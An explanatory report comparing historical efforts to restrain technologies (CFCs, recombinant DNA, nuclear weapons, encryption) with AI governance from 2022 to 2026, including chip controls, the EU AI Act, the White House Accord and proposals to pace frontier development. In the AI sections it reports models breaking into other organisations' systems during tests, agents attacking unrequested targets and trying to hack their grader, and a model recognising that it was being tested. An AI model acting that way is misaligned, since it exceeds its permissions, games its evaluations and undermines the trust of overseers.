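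Cheating is difficult to hide because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although members were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, now also differ, and members have asked their scientists to explain why.

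### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a modified strain might escape and give people cancer or make infections untreatable.

In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria. Berg later wrote that every academic and industrial laboratory complied, according to Vermeer's 2024 RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. Berg was not a neutral witness, but historians have found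 no major breach.

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, low air pressure to keep germs in, or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biology, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. The NIH enforced them through its grants, so private companies did not have to comply, though most said they would.

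The NIH substantially relaxed the limits at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Tests had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in the gut, and nobody had fallen ill. The company Genentech had already made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. At most, the pause and the strictest rules delayed some laboratories by a few years.

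Critics of Asilomar object that the people who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules. Vermeer notes that lawyers, journalists and officials attended, but *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the participants as almost entirely life scientists. Outsiders could watch the debate but did not set the agenda, and the organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes.

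The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, added its own rules to the scientists'. On the evening the NIH published its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a special hearing on them. A board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents met in public twice a week that autumn, and the council had threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and laboratory inspections. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge, probably more because of its universities than its ordinance, but the stricter rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

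A more serious weakness was that nobody could check compliance. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was building a secret programme to develop biological weapons, some of them genetically engineered. Gene splicing needs only benchtop equipment, so inspectors can't identify the work from the outside of a building.

Later efforts to restrict the editing of human genes have been less orderly. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called in 2015 for a pause on editing human embryos that would grow into children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Some foreign researchers had known of his plans and not stopped him. A court sent him to prison for three years. Vermeer thinks agreement was easier in 1975 because the biologists kept to questions of safety, which experiments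 could settle. Embryo editing also raises ethical questions, which involve far more people.

### Nuclear weapons

The first attempts to restrict nuclear weapons relied on secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals later held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as a sign that a bomb was possible and pressed their government to act. After the war, American law automatically classified new ideas in whole categories of nuclear science. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

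Materials are easier to guard than ideas. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.71% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. If an enrichment plant throws away material that still contains 0.3%, the natural uranium it needs for each kilogram of 90% product is

(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 219 kg

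The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. That is about 28 kg of 90% uranium, made from some 6 tonnes of natural uranium. Producing it would take about 6,000 of Iran's first-model centrifuges running for a year. A government can hide such a plant for a while, but it has to buy unusual parts and build large buildings.

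The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is built around this bottleneck. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to get one and opened its civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. In return, members could use nuclear power. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme beside the sites it had declared, so the agency asked members to let it inspect undeclared sites too.

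In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Kennedy's number is a weak estimate of what would have happened without limits, since he was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and had reason to stress the danger. But Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could have built weapons and did not.

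The treaty was only one reason for this. Many of those countries had American protection, which gave them some of the security of a bomb without the expense. In South Korea, protection and the bottleneck in bomb material worked together. Park Chung-hee, who launched the heavy industry drive, also began a secret weapons programme. Because plutonium was scarce, he tried to buy a French plant for extracting it, which gave Washington a purchase to block. The United States threatened to withdraw its support, South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, and the sale collapsed the following year.

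Peaceful nuclear power is the weak point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enriching uranium to 4%, for a power station, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%. American and Canadian help with civil technology sped up some weapons programmes. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

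At the start of 2026, nearly every country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was under heavy strain. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, Iran stopped cooperating fully with the IAEA, and at the end of the year inspectors could not verify where the uranium was. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, which makes it harder to claim that the nuclear powers are keeping their commitment to pursue disarmament.

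### Encryption

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. Then banks and companies began sending valuable data between computers, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research, and an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its conference might break arms export law. Newspapers portrayed the agency as harassing scientists.

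The NSA did better when it began talking openly with academics in 1979. Researchers accepted that some of their papers might threaten national security, and the agency accepted limits on what it could review. Vermeer attributes the controls' early success to this agreement. The agreement broke down as commercial demand grew and officials made decisions without consulting companies.

American law classed encryption products as munitions. By the 1990s companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, used about 250 computers at Berkeley to test 100 billion keys an hour, and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 11 hours, while trying every 128-bit key takes about 4 × 10²³ years.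 Using the longer key takes almost no extra computing, so foreign companies could sell strong encryption for the same price as the American exports that a student could break.

Officials also could not stop people from copying encryption software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and it was soon on computers around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover books, so supporters later printed the program's code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Federal courts began to treat code as protected speech. A 1996 report from the US National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government dropped most of the export limits in 2000.

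The controls were of some use to the NSA. Vermeer writes that they very likely slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but the determined users whom the agency most wanted to monitor could still get it. American software firms seem to have lost sales abroad. The rules also weakened security at home. Products kept a weak "export-grade" option long after the law stopped requiring one, because a mistake in a standard is hard to correct once millions of devices depend on it. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers showed that attackers could make web connections use this option.

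### What separated the successes

| | CFCs | Gene splicing | Nuclear weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make it | A few dozen companies | Hundreds of laboratories | Governments with large budgets | Anyone with a computer |
| Visible bottleneck | Chemical plants, and the air itself | Mostly none, apart from grants | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None |
| Substitute | New coolants | Safer versions of the same experiments | Protection by an ally | Nothing as good |
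| Agreement on the harm | Strong by 1990 | Strong among biologists | Strong | Weak after the 1980s |
| What a defector gained | Little, once trade rules applied | A short lead | Military power | Better security and more sales |

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, but comparing them gives some hints. Of the four technologies, nuclear weapons give the largest advantage to a state that breaks the limits, yet they spread slowly. This suggests that the bottleneck mattered, because it gave other states time to notice a programme and put pressure on it. Gene splicing had almost no bottleneck. Open laboratories still held back because biologists agreed on the danger and had to wait only a short time, but this restraint did not bind a government willing to work in secret.

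Limits on encryption failed on nearly every row of the table. They succeeded only while few people wanted encryption and the NSA had the academics' consent. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any control that depends on stopping software from spreading. That warning also applies to AI models, though less to the chips that run them.

Negotiators can improve some of these conditions. In 1985 a country outside a CFC agreement could have profited from selling CFCs to everyone else, poorer countries had no reason to pay for a problem that rich ones had caused, and the best coolants had no replacement. Trade rules, the fund and the threat of a ban changed all three. South Korea's allies increased the penalties for building a bomb and also reduced the country's need for one. Nobody found a comparable offer for encryption, because customers were paying for the same secrecy that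 the NSA feared.

### Did anyone give up something valuable?

Barnett and his co-authors argue that people abandon a technology only when it offers no large and quick advantage. CFCs fit that view reasonably well, since people stopped using the gases without giving up refrigerators. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looks for cases that are harder for this view to explain, in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others.

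The project has investigated three technologies. The values in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere (geoengineering) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and local protest |
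| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | Ethics boards and medical norms |

These figures are rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost of resisting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. It also says that trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving "many thousands of lives". Earlier approval would also have helped less than the table implies, because factories could make only a limited number of doses in early 2021.

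Even much lower values would show that societies sometimes leave large benefits unused. The group's main explanation is social norms, which are especially strong when regulations back them. A drug company that had infected volunteers against the regulator's wishes would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Blame also plays a part, because regulators get into trouble for approving harmful products but rarely for blocking useful ones.

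The group acknowledges that the cases are weaker evidence about temptation, mainly because it is unsure whether anyone in particular could have captured the value. Pfizer would have sold roughly the same number of doses either way, and cleaner air from a nuclear plant benefits people who never pay the company. These examples count against the claim that societies never give up anything valuable, but not against the narrower claim that people rarely give up something that brings them a quick advantage of their own. Because the group searched for cases of restraint, its project also cannot show how often restraint fails.

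Nuclear weapons are a better test of the narrower claim, since a government that builds them keeps the benefit. Dozens of governments refrained from building them, but many had an ally's protection instead. Barnett and his co-authors can count that protection as a substitute, though governments created it partly to stop the weapons spreading.

Restrictions can also make a technology less attractive over time. The group points out that the cost of nuclear power had been falling as the world built more of it, until protest and regulation reduced the number of new plants around 1970 and left builders fewer chances to learn by doing. This explanation fits France only in part, because costs there rose even while EDF was building quickly.

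Geoengineering is in a similar position. Critics oppose experiments because nobody has shown that it is safe, but showing that would require experiments. The taboo on the subject weakened after 2006, when a prominent climate journal opened it to debate, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The ozone assessment due at the end of 2026 examines how spraying aerosols into the stratosphere would affect the ozone layer, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Holding back has been easy while warming has been modest. Spraying would cost an estimated $1–10 billion a year, so a single large country could afford to start alone, and several summers of deadly heat would give it a reason to.

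## Attempts to steer AI, 2022 to 2026

AI models are software, and governments had little success when they tried to contain encryption software. The chips that train AI models are easier to control because only a few companies can make them. The United States has relied on this to restrict China's access to them since October 2022. Other measures are meant to speed AI up, slow it down or change how companies build it.

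| Measure | Start | Effect on AI | Tests one can apply by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, United States | August 2022 | Speeds up American chipmaking | Aim and correction, in part |
| Chip export controls, United States | October 2022 | Restrict it in China | Aim and correction, in part |
| AI Act, European Union | August 2024 | Restricts some uses, redirects others | Correction |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Redirects effort towards safety checks | None until the first deadline |
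| Draft export controls, China | October 2026 | Restrict the transfer of Chinese AI abroad | None |
| US-Chinese statements | November 2026 | Might restrict military uses | None |
| Proposals to pace development | July to November 2026 | Would slow it down | None |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | Slows one company | Counterfactual, from a simulation |

### Chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any AI chip that passed thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Processing performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Data exchange speed matters because thousands of chips work together to train a large model. The department also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines. A few weeks earlier Jake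 Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

A chip needed a licence only if it passed both thresholds, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a version for China with slower links:

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance (threshold 4,800) | Link speed in gigabytes per second (threshold 600) |
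|---|---|---|
| H100, sold elsewhere | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800, for China from 2023 | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20, for China from 2024 | about 2,400 | 900 |

The department closed this gap a year later by dropping the link threshold. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had legally bought the 2,048 H800s it used to train its V3 model. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow at training models but good at running finished ones, and had faster memory than the H100. Honda had similarly enlarged a sports car to fit a category that MITI proposed.

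Some chips reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American policy also changed repeatedly. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 the president said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue.

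The controls made computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money. Chinese chipmakers also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so they produce advanced chips with older equipment at greater cost. But the American lead in models has stayed small. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a strong supporter of the controls, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

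Nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the controls. The controls may also have helped the industry they were meant to hold back. China had been subsidising chipmakers since 2014, but its AI companies preferred Nvidia's products. When that supply became unreliable, they had to buy more from domestic makers such as Huawei. The Napoleonic blockade sheltered French cotton mills in much the same way, though French mills could copy British machines more easily than Huawei can copy a modern chip factory.

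Supporters want Congress to tighten the controls and make them harder for a president to relax. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Under the AI Overwatch bill, Congress could block sales of advanced chips, as it can with arms sales.

### Chips made in America

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States and a tax credit for 25% of their investment. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. In 2024 the commerce secretary set a target of making a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips in the United States by 2030, up from none in 2022.

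Taiwan's TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and now makes Nvidia's AI chips there, among others. This is progress towards the law's aim, but TSMC had announced a $12 billion Arizona plant in May 2020, more than two years before the law passed. It raised its planned investment to $40 billion a few months after the law passed, and to $165 billion in 2025, when President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The subsidy, the threatened tariffs and the surge in demand for AI chips all gave TSMC reasons to expand in Arizona, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

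Arizona's chips also cost more, by 5 to 20% according to AMD, a chip designer and TSMC customer. The extra money buys some security, because a war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. That security is hard to value, as with a Dutch dike, because it depends on the chance of a disaster that may never happen. The chance of a war is also harder to estimate than that of a flood, because there is no equivalent of fifty years of tide records.

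Intel, the largest American recipient, has done less well. It postponed its new factory in Ohio from 2025 to at least 2030. In August 2025 the government converted grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Taxpayers may profit if Intel recovers, but the government will find it harder to stop supporting a company it partly owns.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use, banning a few uses and imposing strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Legislators were still debating the draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they later added separate obligations for these models.

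The strictest of these apply to models that may pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice, so the number of chip-days needed to reach the threshold is

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would take 10,000 chips 29 days. Developers of such models must test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Operations are easy to count, but they are only a rough guide to danger, because better methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

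The Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and the EU has already postponed the part that covers the most companies. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| Rules | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
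| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because standards bodies were late in writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Many companies and the American government had also lobbied against the rules. The EU can clearly correct its own law, which counts in its favour on the fourth test. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how much harm high-risk systems do before December 2027.

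There is little evidence yet that the Act has changed how companies build models. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that helps developers show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but all three had published safety frameworks by May 2024, before the Act came into force, so much of what they promised in the code was already their policy.

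### The White House Accord

American presidents have relied mostly on promises from companies. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Biden signed an executive order on AI the next month, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

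On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of checks:

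1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking was a response to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar ones.

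The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies and the president's AI task force set dates on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives them:

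- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported the same dates on 6 December.

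The Accord is more specific than the promises of 2023, and in January anyone will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditors do any good. The companies will write the standards, and the auditors will report to the board of the company that hired them, so the public may not learn what they find. Some of this was happening anyway. Two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.

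### China's rules and the leaders' talks

China is preparing its own export controls on AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including ones for building models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to transfer them abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers a company installing a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners using a Chinese model through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers.

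That exemption is sensible, since a government cannot recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. It may also make it simpler for a Chinese company that wants foreign customers to release a model openly than to license it privately. New open releases might still need approval, though, because simplified licensing is planned for open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that it wants to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

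China has used such a list before. In August 2020 it restricted the export of recommendation algorithms while the Trump administration was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale, and no sale went through that year. The new list could give it similar influence over foreign companies that want to buy Chinese AI firms.

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found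 no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

The United States and China had already gone about this far in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A wider promise about military decisions would be much harder to verify, because an inspector examining a drone cannot tell whether a person approved its last target. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 is a smaller step, but its use will be easier to verify.

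### The case for slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but none did. *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal published in July 2026, had been signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies by September, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories believe their companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

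The signatories asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

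In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He expects a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

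He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on that work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he outlined a law to bring this about. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements:

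- Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine it.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- The government could block the release or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

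He still rejects a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

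### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated the effect of these steps with a simulation of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the simulation the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January will benefit from what researchers learned in the extra weeks.

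A waiting period works differently because it applies to every new model. Suppose that AI capability, by some measure, grows at a rate r per month when companies use each model for research immediately. With a wait of w months, research always depends on a model that is w months old. If growth settles at a lower rate g, the older model is weaker by a factor of e^(−gw), so

g = r·e^(−gw)

With an illustrative r of 0.3, a two-month wait lowers g to about 0.2, so a tenfold improvement takes 11.5 months instead of 7.7, a delay of almost four months. A 14-day wait delays it by about one month.

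The forecasters' much more detailed simulation gives similar results:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their figures are not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, about a third of the shortest extra time Amodei said he wanted. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. All of these medians are very uncertain, because nobody has observed AI research running without people.

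Anthropic's training delay could still be worthwhile despite its small effect on capabilities. The company said it wanted better security and alignment, and six weeks could be enough to fix a known weakness. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay succeeded until they see what Anthropic changed.

### Too little, too much or the wrong people

Many critics think the proposals are far too weak. Lifland supports most of them but wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably take much longer than America's lead over China lasts. If he is right, even a well-designed American law would not provide enough time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand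 Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, but that Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

Others object to who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public, which it did in November. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. This is a strong objection to the voluntary steps and to the Accord, but it applies less to the November proposal, which would let the government block a model.

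David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulators who end up serving the companies they oversee, for instance by writing rules that keep out competitors. Established companies often do gain from regulation. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $10 million audit that could ruin a start-up. MITI's plan for the car industry would have shut out Honda.

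Parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge poorly. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. A waiting period would also burden the leading company most, since it applies only to models much stronger than existing ones. The charge will be easier to judge once Congress has a bill to consider, because much depends on which companies the rules cover and who licenses the testers.

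## Which historical lessons apply to transformative AI

Most current AI measures are too new to judge by their results. The best evidence on whether governments could steer transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) therefore comes from older technologies. No past case resembles AI in every respect, but on each of seven features one case comes closest:

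| Feature | Closest case | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Known target to copy | Japan's Fifth Generation project | Nobody has built what the leaders are aiming for |
| Control of a bottleneck | Nuclear weapons | Few suppliers make something essential |
| Measurable results | South Korea's export drive | Customers can refuse a bad product |
| Time to learn from mistakes | Brazil's protected computers | The frontier moves faster than the policy |
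| Reversibility | Encryption | Nobody can recall published software |
| Rival states | Nuclear weapons | The first to succeed may gain military power |
| Who holds the expertise | Gene splicing | The people doing the work know its dangers best |

### Targets and tests

Companies that trail the leaders can study working models, so Japan's methods in steel suit them better than those of the Fifth Generation project. The leaders have nothing to copy, but unlike the Fifth Generation project, they have a method that keeps giving better results as they scale it up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year.

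No country has yet gone through a transition to AI that outperforms people at most work, so governments can't use another country's experience as a guide to the outcome they want.

An AI model's usefulness is easy to measure. Customers stop paying for a model that writes broken code, just as American builders could refuse bad Korean pipe. But customers are poorly placed to judge whether the model would be safe if it had more power or if less trustworthy people used it. Safety tests are also easier to fool than export markets, because a capable model may recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. A government that followed Korea's example and backed whichever companies sold most would select for capability and learn little about safety.

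### RAND's comparison and the bottleneck

In 2024 Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asked whether each technology posed safety or security risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that authorities could control. Nuclear technology met all four conditions, while encryption met only the first two. He then described three ways AI might turn out:

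- If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can track, an agency like the IAEA might work. It would have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own AI.
- If AI poses little risk, industry bodies could set standards by consensus, as they did for the internet.
- If dangerous AI is cheap to build, aggressive controls could backfire, as they did with encryption. Governments would do better to build shared norms with researchers, as biologists did at Asilomar.

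An AI capability could go from expensive to cheap within a few years. Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, so that amount barely changes. But if the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will drop to 1/243 of today's level in five years. A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $4 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Controlling chips can affect who gets a capability first, but probably cannot keep it scarce for long.

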